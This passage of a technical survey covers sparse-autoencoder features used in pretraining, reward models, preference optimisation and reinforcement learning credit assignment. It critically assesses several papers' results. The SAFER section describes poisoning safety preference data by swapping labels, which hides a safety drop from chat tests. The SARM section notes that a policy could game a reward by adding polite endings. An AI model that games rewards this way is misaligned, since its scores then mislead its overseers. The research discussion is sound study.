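Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, insert a complete SAE into a model to try to transfer reasoning ability. In the first stage of their method, SAE-Tuning, they train an SAE on activations from one layer of a source model as the model processes maths questions and answers. In the second, they freeze the SAE and place it after the same layer of a target model, so that later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

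Wang and colleagues train only small matrices added to the target model. The loss is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's next-token predictions with and without the SAE. The SAE reads the model's activations as they change throughout training, which rewards activations that the SAE can reconstruct without disturbing the output. At the end, the researchers remove the SAE and keep the added matrices.

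The target is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The scores below are averages over six maths and science benchmarks, after training on the STILL dataset.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.18 |
| SFT on the same questions and answers | 39.00 |
| SAE-Tuning with a general-purpose SAE | 44.99 |
| SAE-Tuning with an SAE adapted to a model trained by reinforcement learning | 47.28 |
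| SAE-Tuning with a new SAE trained on the target model itself | 48.06 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.16 |

SAE-Tuning took about 20 minutes and cost about $1, including the SAE. Wang and colleagues report that, in the best case, reinforcement learning cost more than 2,000 times as much.

The differences between versions are hard to interpret. Two of the six benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 questions each, so one more right answer on either raises the overall average by 0.56 points. When Wang and colleagues took the source model from different points in its reinforcement learning run, the final average was 44.73 with the source at step 0, 47.98 at step 1 and 44.43 at step 10. A single training step is unlikely to improve the source model's reasoning by three points, so chance can probably move these averages by about that much. The gain over the starting model seems more reliable, since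 every SAE-tuned model they tested scored above 44.

It is less clear that the SAE transfers reasoning. In the most successful version in the table, the source and target are the same model, so the SAE has no better reasoner to learn from. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability was already latent in the model. They also trained add-on matrices on two other Qwen models, one a general model with no specialised maths training, and attached them to the reasoning model without further training, which gave scores of 47.86 and 47.54. Wang and colleagues read this as evidence that reasoning is a portable module. The scores would also fit a simpler explanation, that this kind of training helps about as much whatever the SAE has learned.

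Comparing against the SFT baseline can't show which of the two accounts is right. The training examples put the final answer where the model would normally write its reasoning, so SFT teaches the model to skip the reasoning. SAE-Tuning uses the same text but never trains the model to reproduce it. The baseline therefore lacks the SAE and has a different, probably harmful objective. A fairer comparison would keep the KL loss and replace the SAE with a random dictionary or with principal components that reconstruct the activations about as well.

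The number of reasoning features at a layer doesn't predict the score from applying SAE-Tuning there. Wang and colleagues define reasoning features as those active on the markers that open and close the model's reasoning and on no other part of the prompt. They applied SAE-Tuning at 26 layers in turn. The best score, 49.42, came from layer 18, which had no reasoning features. Layer 19 had the most, five, and scored 47.66. The researchers also found that a curve with three peaks fits the feature counts and the scores in similar ways, but the scores range only from 45.48 to 49.42, little more than the chance variation in the earlier series.

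### CoCoMix: predicting features during pretraining

Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), at Meta, bring SAE features in much earlier. Their *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* introduces Continuous Concept Mixing, or CoCoMix, in which a new model learns to predict features and words together:

1. GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, reads the training text, and an SAE converts its activations into features.
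2. Each feature gets a score, its activation multiplied by the gradient of GPT-2's next-token loss with respect to it. The highest-scoring features at each token become the targets.
3. The new model predicts those features from its own hidden state partway through its layers. The error adds a second cross-entropy term to the ordinary next-token loss.
4. The model compresses its predictions into a single vector and places it in the sequence beside the token's hidden state, where later layers can read both.

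The score in step 2 is closely related to the decomposition Goodfire uses to show what a text would teach. CoCoMix uses the score to pick the features that matter most for the next word. Even an active feature, such as one for the general topic of a page, may do little to determine that word.

In CoCoMix, the SAE takes activations from GPT-2 as input. GPT-2 stays fixed, so training the new model can't change the activations used to create the targets. After training, the new model no longer needs GPT-2 or the SAE, because it makes its own feature predictions. Developers can change those predictions to steer what it writes.

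Tack and colleagues trained CoCoMix models with up to 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The largest matched ordinary pretraining with 21.5% fewer tokens. CoCoMix also outperformed knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to imitate a teacher's word predictions, and a method that inserts "pause" tokens, which carry no information but give the model extra positions to compute with. CoCoMix also adds positions, so the second comparison tests whether its gain comes only from the extra computation. Predicting the features and inserting the resulting vector both contributed to the gain.

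Features from a 124-million-parameter model helped a model more than ten times its size. The targets apparently don't have to come from a model as good as the one being trained, which reduces the compute needed to set up the method.

However, training on fewer tokens does not necessarily save computation, because each inserted vector is an extra position for every later layer to process. If a model inserts the vectors halfway through its layers, the later half processes twice as many positions, and each token takes roughly 1.5 times as much computation. With 21.5% fewer tokens, the total would be about 1.18 times that of ordinary pretraining, not counting the computation needed to run GPT-2 and the SAE. The method is therefore more attractive when good text is scarce than when computing power is scarce.

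## Building reward models and preference objectives from features

Preference training needs a way to determine which of two responses is better. Researchers have built reward models from SAE features to do this, mainly so that people can see why one response scores higher than another. They have also added features to preference objectives such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model.

### From a hidden state to a score

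An ordinary reward model is a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. It reads the prompt and the response, takes the hidden state h at the last token, and computes

reward = w · h + b

Training uses pairs of responses and the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(reward of preferred − reward of rejected)

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The weights w have one entry for each of the thousands of numbers in h. Those numbers have no clear meaning on their own, so reading the weights explains very little.

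### SARM: a score that adds up features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put an SAE between the hidden state and the score. They call the result SARM. They first train a top-k SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the activation at the last token of each sentence, because they want features for the meaning of a whole passage and not for single words. They then discard the upper half of the language model, attach the SAE's encoder to what is left, and give every feature a weight:

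reward = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

SARM trains on 80,000 ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The SAE encoder stays frozen, but training updates the weights and the remaining layers of the language model. This changes the encoder's inputs, so what activates a feature can shift. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4o label the features from texts that activate them in the finished reward model.

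The example below uses invented activations and three of SARM's real weights, multiplied by 10,000. A user asks how to read a coworker's email. Response A gives working instructions, and response B declines and suggests talking to the employer.

| Feature | Weight | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | 8.0 | 6 | 1 |
| Ethical considerations | 7.1 | 0 | 2 |
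| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **30.4** | **22.2** |

Response A scores higher because its technical content outweighs the harm. If a developer doubles the third weight to −17.6, A drops to 12.8 while B stays at 22.2 because the harm feature is inactive in B, so the ranking reverses without any retraining.

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses. This raised the scores of good answers to safety prompts and left the scores of all other responses almost unchanged. A larger positive weight necessarily raises the score of any response that activates the feature, so the useful finding is that few other responses activated it. The researchers don't report whether the edited model ranked responses more accurately.

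On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model picks the best of several responses, SARM did well for its size.

| Reward model | Parameters | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, from an 8B model | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | undisclosed | 72.3 |
| Tulu 3 | 70 billion | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Llama | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| SARM, from a 3B model | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |

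Skywork-Llama is probably the closest comparison, because SARM uses Skywork's preference data. SARM leads it by 1.8 points, but about 70% of that lead comes from one of the six categories, Ties, which covers questions with several equally good answers. SARM scored 2.9 points lower on safety.

The experiments don't show that the SAE caused the lead, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, an ordinary linear head on the same half of the same model. They did find that a trained encoder beats a random one of the same size, which lowered the score to 68.4. An SAE trained on all tokens instead of sentence endings scored 71.5. They didn't train a language model on SARM's scores.

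### SparseRM: a small scorer for small datasets

*SparseRM* is meant for developers with only about a thousand labelled pairs. It leaves the language model frozen and builds the scorer in three steps:

1. Run the preferred and rejected responses through an SAE. Find the 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses by the widest margin, and the 128 with the widest margin the other way.
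2. For each new response, take the dot product of the last token's activation with each of these 256 directions.
3. Feed the 256 numbers to a network with one hidden layer, which outputs the score. Training pushes the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

The scorer has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for competing reward models. On Gemma 2 9B, it picked the better response 94.4% of the time on SafeRLHF (a safety dataset), 90.2% on red-teaming prompts, and 93.6% on TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions).

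The choice of directions has only a modest effect on accuracy. With 256 random directions, accuracy was 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. With the whole activation and no SAE, it was 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%, as good as SparseRM or slightly better. The raw activation already contains the information needed for scoring, and random directions retain most of it.

The argument for the SAE therefore depends on how well policies trained using the scores perform. In each of five rounds, the policy writes pairs of responses, one intended to be better than the other. SparseRM discards the pairs in which the response intended to be better scores lower, and the policy trains on the rest with DPO. The table gives the trained policies' accuracy.

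| Model and filter | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, no filter | 73.4% | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SparseRM | 79.5% | 67.0% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no filter | 78.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, whole activation | 78.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SparseRM | 79.9% | 60.4% | 65.2% |

Filtering clearly helps the smaller model. Filtering with GeneralizableRM, a conventional reward model, helped it about as much (79.4%, 67.8% and 59.3%), so SparseRM's main advantage is that it has only 1/300 as many trainable parameters.

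SparseRM's lead over the whole activation is at most 1.2 points. The safety test has 1,000 examples, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The paper attributes the lead to raw activations changing more than projections do between the human-labelled pairs and the policy's own writing. As evidence, it reports that the two kinds of text have more similar projections than raw activations. But similarities in two different spaces are hard to compare, and the alignment runs don't include random directions, which might have shown the same benefit.

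### SAFER: finding the pairs that teach safety

A reward model's features can also show which training pairs shaped it. In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an SAE on the models' activations. They ranked features by how differently each responded to preferred and rejected answers, asked GPT-4o to rate the top ones for relevance to safety, and kept the 32 that got the highest rating.

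Those of these features that are more active in preferred answers are labelled "safe", and the rest "unsafe". An answer's score is the sum of its safe activations minus the sum of its unsafe ones, divided by its length. A pair's score is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A high pair score means the pair provides a strong safety signal, while a low or negative one suggests it is mislabelled or unhelpful.

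To test the scores, Li and colleagues damaged the data by swapping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, so that the unsafe answer counted as preferred. They also cleaned the data by removing the lowest-scoring pairs. They then trained new reward models and tested them on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

| Change to the data | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
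| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Swap 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Swap 5%, by reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Swap 5%, by SAFER | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Remove 4%, random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Remove 4%, by SAFER | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |

Swapping 5% of the labels lowered the safety score by about 20 points without reducing chat quality, so a developer who tested only chat would miss the drop. Swapping 0.5%, or about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.1.

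Cleaning has a smaller effect, 1.2 to 2.1 points more than removing pairs at random. The effect seems real, because SAFER's selection beat random removal on safety at all five removal rates for both models. However, Li and colleagues use the same labels they are cleaning to learn which features are safe, so the method finds pairs that disagree with the general pattern but would miss an error that runs through the whole dataset.

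The comparison with reward differences is also somewhat unfair to the baseline, because it picks pairs on any subject, while SAFER uses GPT-4o's judgement of what concerns safety. Having GPT-4o rate the pairs directly would test whether the SAE is necessary.

### SteerRM: suppressing a taste for formatting

Reward models often prefer a response with headings, bullet points and bold text to the same response in plain text. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduce this bias in trained reward models without retraining them. They have GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and then remove the formatting while keeping every word. They rank features by how much more active they are on the Markdown version on average, divided by a measure of how much that difference varies, and select the top ten across the first ten layers. Most of the highest-ranked features are in layers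 1 to 3.

When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM runs the activations through the SAE, sets the chosen features to zero, and passes the reconstruction on to the next layer.

The RM-Bench test has an Easy part where the correct answer has the better formatting, a Hard part where the wrong answer does, and a Normal part where both answers are formatted the same way. Averaged over six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the Hard part rose from 46.2% to 53.5%. Accuracy on the Easy part fell from 88.1% to 83.0% because the models could no longer use formatting to pick the right answer. Normal accuracy fell by 1.0 point.

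A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same on all three parts. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. Some of the remaining gap may come from length or other style differences that these ten features don't cover.

Sun and colleagues argue that the SAE is necessary because a simpler method failed. That method subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations at each layer, and it reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. But it subtracts the same vector from both responses, which doesn't remove the difference between them, and it repeats the subtraction at every layer. On two of the models, Easy accuracy fell to about 20% while Hard accuracy rose to about 81%. Those models could still distinguish the responses but apparently now scored plain text higher, so the method seems to have overcorrected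 for Markdown rather than destroyed their ability to judge responses. Projecting out the Markdown direction, as in ablation, would have been a fairer test.

The features also transfer between reward models, but with a trade-off in accuracy. When Sun and colleagues applied the features they found in a Skywork model to Tulu 3's reward model, Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 37.7 and the overall average fell by 6.5.

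### Feature-level Preference Optimization

Yin and colleagues add a feature constraint to a DPO-style objective and call the method Feature-level Preference Optimization (FPO). Write ℓ(y) for the average log-probability per token that the model in training gives a response y. Then

loss = −log σ(u)

u = β[ℓ(preferred) − ℓ(rejected)] − m − δ

Here m is the value of the first term for the reference model, and δ is the feature constraint:

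δ = α[D(rejected) − D(preferred)]

D(y) measures how much the SAE feature activations of the model in training differ from those of the reference model on a response y. FPO averages each model's activations over the response's tokens, keeps the features that are strongest in either model, and computes the mean squared difference between the two models on those features.

Yin and colleagues block the gradient through D(preferred), so the constraint δ directly restrains the features only on rejected responses. Because δ is inside σ, its effect weakens as the model learns to separate a pair. The gradient carries a factor of σ(−u), which falls from 0.5 when u is 0 to 0.02 when u is 4. SASFT's language penalty doesn't weaken in this way.

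FPO's constraint replaces the one in TDPO, an earlier method that compares the two models' probabilities for every word in the vocabulary at every position. For a response of 1,024 tokens, that is about 262 million numbers. FPO needs only a few dozen feature averages per response, and because the reference values are stored in advance, the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. In the FPO paper's tests, FPO used about 17% less GPU memory than TDPO-2, the improved version of TDPO, and about as much as SimPO, though the preparation takes extra time.

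Yin and colleagues' results are more modest than their claim of a gain of more than 5 points in win rate "compared to state-of-the-art baselines". The table gives FPO's win rate against each alternative on AlpacaEval 2, where 50% is a tie.

| Opponent | Gemma 2 2B | 2B, adjusted for length | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.1% | 54.7% | 52.4% |
| DPO | 50.8% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| SimPO | 52.2% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
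| TDPO-1 | 54.4% | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| TDPO-2 | 54.0% | 50.9% | 49.9% |

FPO's 5-point gain is over the model before any preference training. With 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so none of FPO's length-adjusted leads over other preference methods is clearly real. FPO is best understood as a way to get roughly TDPO-2's results with less compute.

Yin and colleagues also tried constraining selected features. When they constrained French features, the model answered in French 3% of the time instead of 80%, while German and Italian stayed at 45% and 50%. When they constrained features linked to harmful content, the success rate of attacks fell from 30% to 5%. These effects are large but hard to interpret, because a constraint that holds features near their reference level should preserve the reference model's behaviour, and the results don't include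 that model's own rates.

### What a preference objective pays for

*The Anatomy of Alignment* uses features to find out what preference training teaches. It trains the steering adapter described earlier with SimPO, keeping the language model and the SAE frozen. The method is called Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), although it trains on fixed preference pairs. The adapter reads the activation at one layer and computes a number for every feature. If the number is within a learned threshold of zero, the adapter leaves the feature unchanged. Otherwise it strengthens or weakens the feature by the amount beyond the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.8 becomes +0.3, −0.8 becomes −0.3, and 0.2 becomes 0. The adapter then adds the feature directions, scaled by these amounts, to the activation. A penalty on the size of the changes keeps the number of steered features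 low.

Everything the adapter learns passes through named features, so the researchers could use a language model to sort them. Among the features were "alignment" features, which represent concepts such as honesty and safety, and "style" features, which represent punctuation, lists and other formatting. In Gemma 2 2B, style features made up 19% of the features normally active on a token but about 50% of those the adapter steered, an increase of 155%. In the 9B model, the increase was 256%. The share of alignment features fell by 44% in the 2B model and 54% in the 9B model, so the adapter steered them relatively less often, but it did not necessarily suppress them.

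To see which features the objective relied on, the researchers switched off the adapter's effect on one group of features at a time and measured the preference loss.

| Steering switched off | Loss, Gemma 2 2B | Loss, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (the original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

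In the 2B model, switching off the style features removed 58% of the adapter's improvement, while switching off the alignment features removed 1%. The preference data, a widely used set called UltraFeedback, apparently rewards good presentation much more than anything labeled as honesty or safety in the SAE. Style explains much less of the improvement in the 9B model, where the figures were 21% and 6%. Switching off both groups removed 45%, so more than half of the improvement remained.

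The sorting also matched human labels less closely for alignment (0.45) than for style (0.76), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Errors in the alignment group would tend to hide that group's effect.

FSRL, presented as a transparent stand-in for ordinary preference training, can produce very different results. On GSM8K, a school maths test, the FSRL adapter lowered the 9B model's score from 75.7% to 0%, while a 9B model fully fine-tuned with SimPO scored 77.8%. Full fine-tuning must have reached a similar loss differently, so it may not rely on the same features.

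### Does a readable weight explain the score?

A list of features and weights explains a reward only if the features account for most of it. In an ordinary reward model, one can split the activation h into the SAE's reconstruction and the error e that the SAE leaves out. Leaving out the constants, the reward is then

reward = a₁(w · d₁) + a₂(w · d₂) + … + w · e

Each feature gets a readable weight, w · dᵢ, but the last term has no label, and it can be large even when the SAE reconstructs well. The toy activation from the first section, (3, 0.9, 1.2), had a top-2 reconstruction of (2.5, 0.6, 0.8), and the squared error was about 4% of the activation's squared length. If the reward model's weights are (0, 1, 1), the reward is 2.1, with 1.4 coming from the reconstruction and 0.7, a third of the total, coming from the unlabeled error.

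SARM avoids this problem because its score uses only the encoder's activations. SparseRM doesn't, because it projects the whole activation onto each direction, which also picks up the error and any overlapping features. Its hidden layer then mixes the projections, so no feature has a single weight. SteerRM discards the error, which changes the reward even when no features are suppressed. Replacing a layer's activations with their reconstructions changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average in the first ten layers and by much more erratic amounts in later layers. Sun and colleagues don't report how reconstruction alone affects accuracy, so it could account for some of SteerRM's effect.

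Even SARM's sums are long, with 192 active features in the larger version, and the few that a person reads may contribute only a small part of the total. Using fewer features might lower the benchmark score only slightly. In the 2025 preprint of the SARM paper, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active features in a smaller version from 48 to 240, and the score stayed between 62.0 and 62.9.

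The labels are the less reliable part. A description can fit a feature's examples and still miss what activates it, as discussed earlier under labelling. One of the three sample texts for SARM's "ethical considerations" feature is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature partly detects polite endings, its positive weight rewards them, and SARM computes its score at the end of the response. A policy trained on that score could learn to add a courteous last line, a form of proxy gaming covered in the discussion of how training spoils features.

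SteerRM's formatting features show that labels can be misleading. An automatic labeller described one feature as "terms related to software installation and usage instructions" and another as references to data structures and functions in programming. The first is most active on Markdown headings and code blocks, and the second on the symbols for bold and italic text. Someone who saw these labels beside large positive weights would conclude that the reward model rewards technical content, when it rewards formatting. Sun and colleagues caught the mistake because they had chosen the features by comparing texts that differed only in formatting. A developer could make the same kind of comparison with a reward model like SARM by changing one property of a response, keeping the words the same, and checking which terms of the sum change.

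## Using features in reinforcement learning

When a model trains on maths or code, a program can grade its responses by checking the final answer or running tests. Each response gets a single grade, which doesn't directly show which steps mattered. Researchers have used SAE features to divide the credit among tokens, and to produce faulty responses that the model rarely writes on its own. Another method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains a small network to choose which features to amplify. The next section covers a riskier approach, which takes the reward itself from a probe.

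### One mark for the whole response

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for rewards that depend only on the finished response. So if one mistake ruins a solution, training discourages the correct steps before it as strongly as the mistake itself.

Much of this noise averages out over enough rollouts, because filler words appear in both right and wrong solutions. But averaging takes many samples, and finer credit assignment could reduce the number needed.

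Finer credit usually comes from a process reward model, which scores each step. Training one requires labels for individual steps, but even experts can find it unclear whether a step in a hard problem is correct, as Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*. Finer credit can also make training less stable, and *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that this instability may outweigh the benefits over a long training run.

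### How SAEPO assigns credit

SAEPO, the method that Zhao and colleagues developed, needs no labels for individual steps. It assumes that a useful step leaves the model in a state resembling those in other correct solutions to the same question. It works as follows:

1. Sample eight rollouts for a question and split them into correct and incorrect ones.
2. Run the changing policy's activations at every token through a frozen SAE.
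3. Compare each token's features with those in the other rollouts for that question. Average the similarities to correct rollouts and to incorrect ones separately.
4. Subtract the second average from the first, and shrink the result if the group is lopsided.
5. Standardise the scores across the batch and add them to the ordinary advantage.

In step 3, SAEPO compares a token with every token in each of the other rollouts, not just the one at the same position, because two rollouts may reach the same intermediate result at different points. It then takes a weighted average of the cosine similarities for each of those rollouts. The weights strongly favour close matches, so a token with a similarity of 0.8 counts about 55 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.6.

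Write s₊ for a token's average similarity to correct rollouts and s₋ for its average similarity to incorrect ones. Then

score = ρ(s₊ − s₋)

ρ = 2 × (size of the smaller group) / (number of rollouts)

With 3 correct and 5 incorrect rollouts, the balance factor ρ is 2 × 3/8, or 0.75. A token with similarities of 0.62 and 0.50 gets a score of 0.75 × (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.09. With an even split, the score would be 0.12. If all eight rollouts are correct or all are incorrect, SAEPO adds nothing because there are no opposing rollouts to compare. If only one is correct, that rollout gets no scores because there is no other correct rollout to compare it with.

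The final advantage of a token is

advantage = ordinary advantage + α × standardised score

with α = 2. Suppose the scores in the batch have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The token above then has a standardised score of 1, which adds 2 to its advantage. In a group with three right answers out of eight, the ordinary advantage is +1.29 for a right rollout and −0.77 for a wrong one. The token ends up with +3.29 or +1.23, so training encourages it even if the solution it belongs to is wrong.

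Such reversals are probably common. Standardised scores typically differ from zero by about 1, so the feature term is often larger than the checker's term. If the scores in this group followed a bell curve and were unrelated to correctness, SAEPO would discourage about 26% of the tokens in correct rollouts and encourage about 35% of those in incorrect ones. The real shares should be lower, since tokens in correct rollouts ought to score higher on average, but a lot depends on whether the score tracks good reasoning.

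Zhao and colleagues prove that, on average over many rollouts, SAEPO credits a token only with the change it causes in the expected score. An earlier mistake could lower the score of everything after it, including steps that follow correctly from a wrong number, but that reduction is the same for every possible next token, so it cancels out.

Zhao and colleagues also show that the feature term pushes the model towards a higher success rate, with some questions counting more than others, as long as an error term is small enough. For the error term to be small enough, solutions with similar features must be about equally likely to reach a right answer. They acknowledge that an SAE that reconstructs activations well doesn't guarantee this.

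### Results on maths and code

Zhao and colleagues tested SAEPO on three base models, with 64,000 rollouts in each maths run. They combined it with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that limits the size of updates based on the whole response instead of single tokens. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks and two code benchmarks.

| Model and algorithm | Maths, plain | Maths, with SAEPO | Code, plain | Code, with SAEPO |
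|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 35.56 | 38.68 | 8.47 | 9.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSPO | 36.63 | 39.55 | 7.69 | 8.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 48.43 | 49.97 | 12.11 | 17.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSPO | 47.73 | 50.15 | 13.03 | 16.60 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GRPO | 35.29 | 41.92 | 8.25 | 10.32 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSPO | 41.71 | 43.07 | 10.16 | 12.08 |

SAEPO improved the average in all 12 comparisons. It also beat three other methods of assigning credit to tokens, none of which uses an SAE, in every comparison.

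SAEPO's largest gain was 6.63 points over plain GRPO, on OLMo in maths. However, plain GRPO did unusually badly there, and plain GSPO reached almost the same score as GRPO with SAEPO. The second-largest gain, 5.57 points on Qwen3-4B in code, came entirely from a set of LeetCode problems, where accuracy rose from 10.96% to 22.81%. Accuracy on the other code benchmark fell slightly. A later section discusses how much of SAEPO's advantage could be due to chance.

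Extracting and comparing the features adds little computation, taking 1.1 seconds of a 92-second training step on Qwen3-1.7B. SAEPO reached plain GRPO's final training accuracy in 1.35 hours, compared with 5.66 hours for GRPO. But the SAE took 8.1 hours to train on the same kind of set-up, so a developer without one would save time overall only from the second run onwards.

The SAE also continued to reconstruct the policy's activations fairly well. Zhao and colleagues ran the same maths solutions through Qwen3-1.7B before and after training with GRPO and SAEPO. The average cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions fell from 0.957 to 0.932, and 94.3% of the 1,000 most frequently active features stayed in the top 1,000. These results suggest that the SAE as a whole still suits the trained policy, although a feature can remain frequently active while the text that activates it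 changes.

### Which tokens get the credit

For each feature, Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores of the tokens on which it was active. The highest-scoring features in geometry problems responded to words such as "spherical", "cylindrical" and "volume", and those in algebra responded to "calculate" and "denominators". Features for punctuation, pronouns and connectives such as "if", "so" and "but" scored lowest.

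They take this as a sign that SAEPO rewards meaningful reasoning. But SAEPO may partly reward the subject's vocabulary, much as the supposed reasoning features discussed earlier often turned out to track typical words. A wrong solution can mention volume as often as a right one, and a model sometimes writes "but" when it catches its own mistake.

Their editing test is better evidence because it changes a single step and keeps the subject the same. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, made one small change to each of several hundred solutions, such as turning "8 × 3 = 24" into "8 × 3 = 25" or correcting the formula for the volume of a cylinder. It then judged both versions without being told which was the original, and the researchers kept the edits it confirmed. To check that the edits mattered, they had the policy finish each solution 32 times from just after the edited step.

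| Edit | Number | Change in score, in standard deviations | Right answers when continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce an error | 304 | −0.58 | 74% → 17% |
| Fix an error | 120 | +0.16 | 15% → 32% |

Both changes in score are in the right direction, and neither 95% confidence interval includes zero. The score changes much less after a fix than after an error, partly because a single fix helps so little. In 23% of cases, the policy did worse after the fix than before.

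The test lacks a useful control, an edit that rewords a step without changing whether it is correct. Text that the policy didn't write may be less similar to both its right and its wrong solutions. This would move the score towards zero, lowering positive scores and raising negative ones. It could partly explain the observed effects of adding errors to good solutions and fixing bad ones.

### Replacing or reversing the features

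To see what the SAE contributes, Zhao and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-1.7B maths run with GRPO and changed only the score.

| Source of the token score | Maths average |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 35.56 |
| Raw hidden states | 36.53 |
| SAE features | 38.68 |
| SAE features, sign reversed | 25.48 |

Reversing the sign made results 13 points worse than SAEPO's and 10 points worse than plain GRPO's. The score therefore contains information about what helps the model. Most of the drop came on the harder tests. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.2% with plain GRPO to 37.8%, while accuracy on the easier GSM8K hardly changed.

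Raw hidden states gave about a third of the gain. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared the SAE with other learned representations by training three encoders of the same width on Qwen3-1.7B's own maths solutions and running SAEPO with each. SAEPO averaged 40.12 with a new SAE, 38.50 with an ordinary autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations with no sparsity requirement, and 35.40 with a network trained to predict whether the solution was correct. The last result was slightly below plain GRPO, even though that network's training objective looks closest to the purpose of the score.

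Other choices matter about as much as the type of encoder. Removing the balance factor lowered the average from 38.68 to 36.90, and matching tokens by position lowered it to 37.41. Reading the SAE features at layer 15 instead of layer 21 gave 35.92, which is almost no gain. Layers 3, 9 and 27 gave averages between those of layers 15 and 21. Doubling α to 4 gave 35.77, so the method can easily put too much weight on the features.

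The weak result for raw hidden states applies to SAEPO's way of comparing them, and Chen and colleagues compare them differently. They divide each solution into overlapping stretches of text and treat the hidden states in each stretch as a cloud of points. The distance between two stretches is the least total movement that would turn one cloud into the other. For each stretch of a correct solution, they find the nearest stretch among the incorrect solutions, and vice versa. The greater the distance between them, the more weight the tokens in the original stretch get.

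On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this distance grew around when the model's chance of finishing correctly began to fall. The link was weaker within single solutions. Between consecutive stretches where the chance of success changed noticeably, the change in that chance had a correlation of −0.42 with the change in distance. Training with the weights improved on GRPO across five maths and five code benchmarks.

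Chen and colleagues multiply the advantage by a positive weight, while SAEPO adds a score to it. Multiplying by a positive weight changes the size of the advantage but not its sign, so a token in a wrong solution never gets a positive advantage. This means the method cannot reward good steps in failed solutions, but a misleading signal also does less harm. Neither paper tests the two rules on the same features.

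### Steering the model into a loop

Credit assignment can only work with responses that the model writes, and some faults, such as endless repetition, rarely appear in the rollouts. *Qwen-Scope* uses steering to add examples of endless repetition to them.

The Qwen team first tried the opposite, steering the model to write better rollouts. This failed because amplifying a feature isn't enough to make a model solve a problem that needs several precise steps. Steering can also make the text less fluent, and rewarding that text highly would teach the model to imitate the unnatural wording along with the answer.

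Making a model produce bad rollouts is easier than making it produce good ones, and awkward wording matters less in a negative example because training makes that text less likely. The team therefore generates all but one rollout in each group normally. For the last, it adds the repetition features' directions to the residual stream at every token so that the model falls into a loop. The reward model scores the whole group, and training continues with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

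For example, suppose a group has seven normal rollouts that each get a reward of 1 and a steered rollout that gets 0. The steered rollout has an advantage of −2.65, and each normal rollout has an advantage of +0.38. If the group had instead been eight normal rollouts with a reward of 1, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

The team tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, after some supervised fine-tuning. They measured how often the models fell into endless repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts. With steered rollouts, the rate dropped sharply early in training and kept falling to a very low level at all three sizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly.

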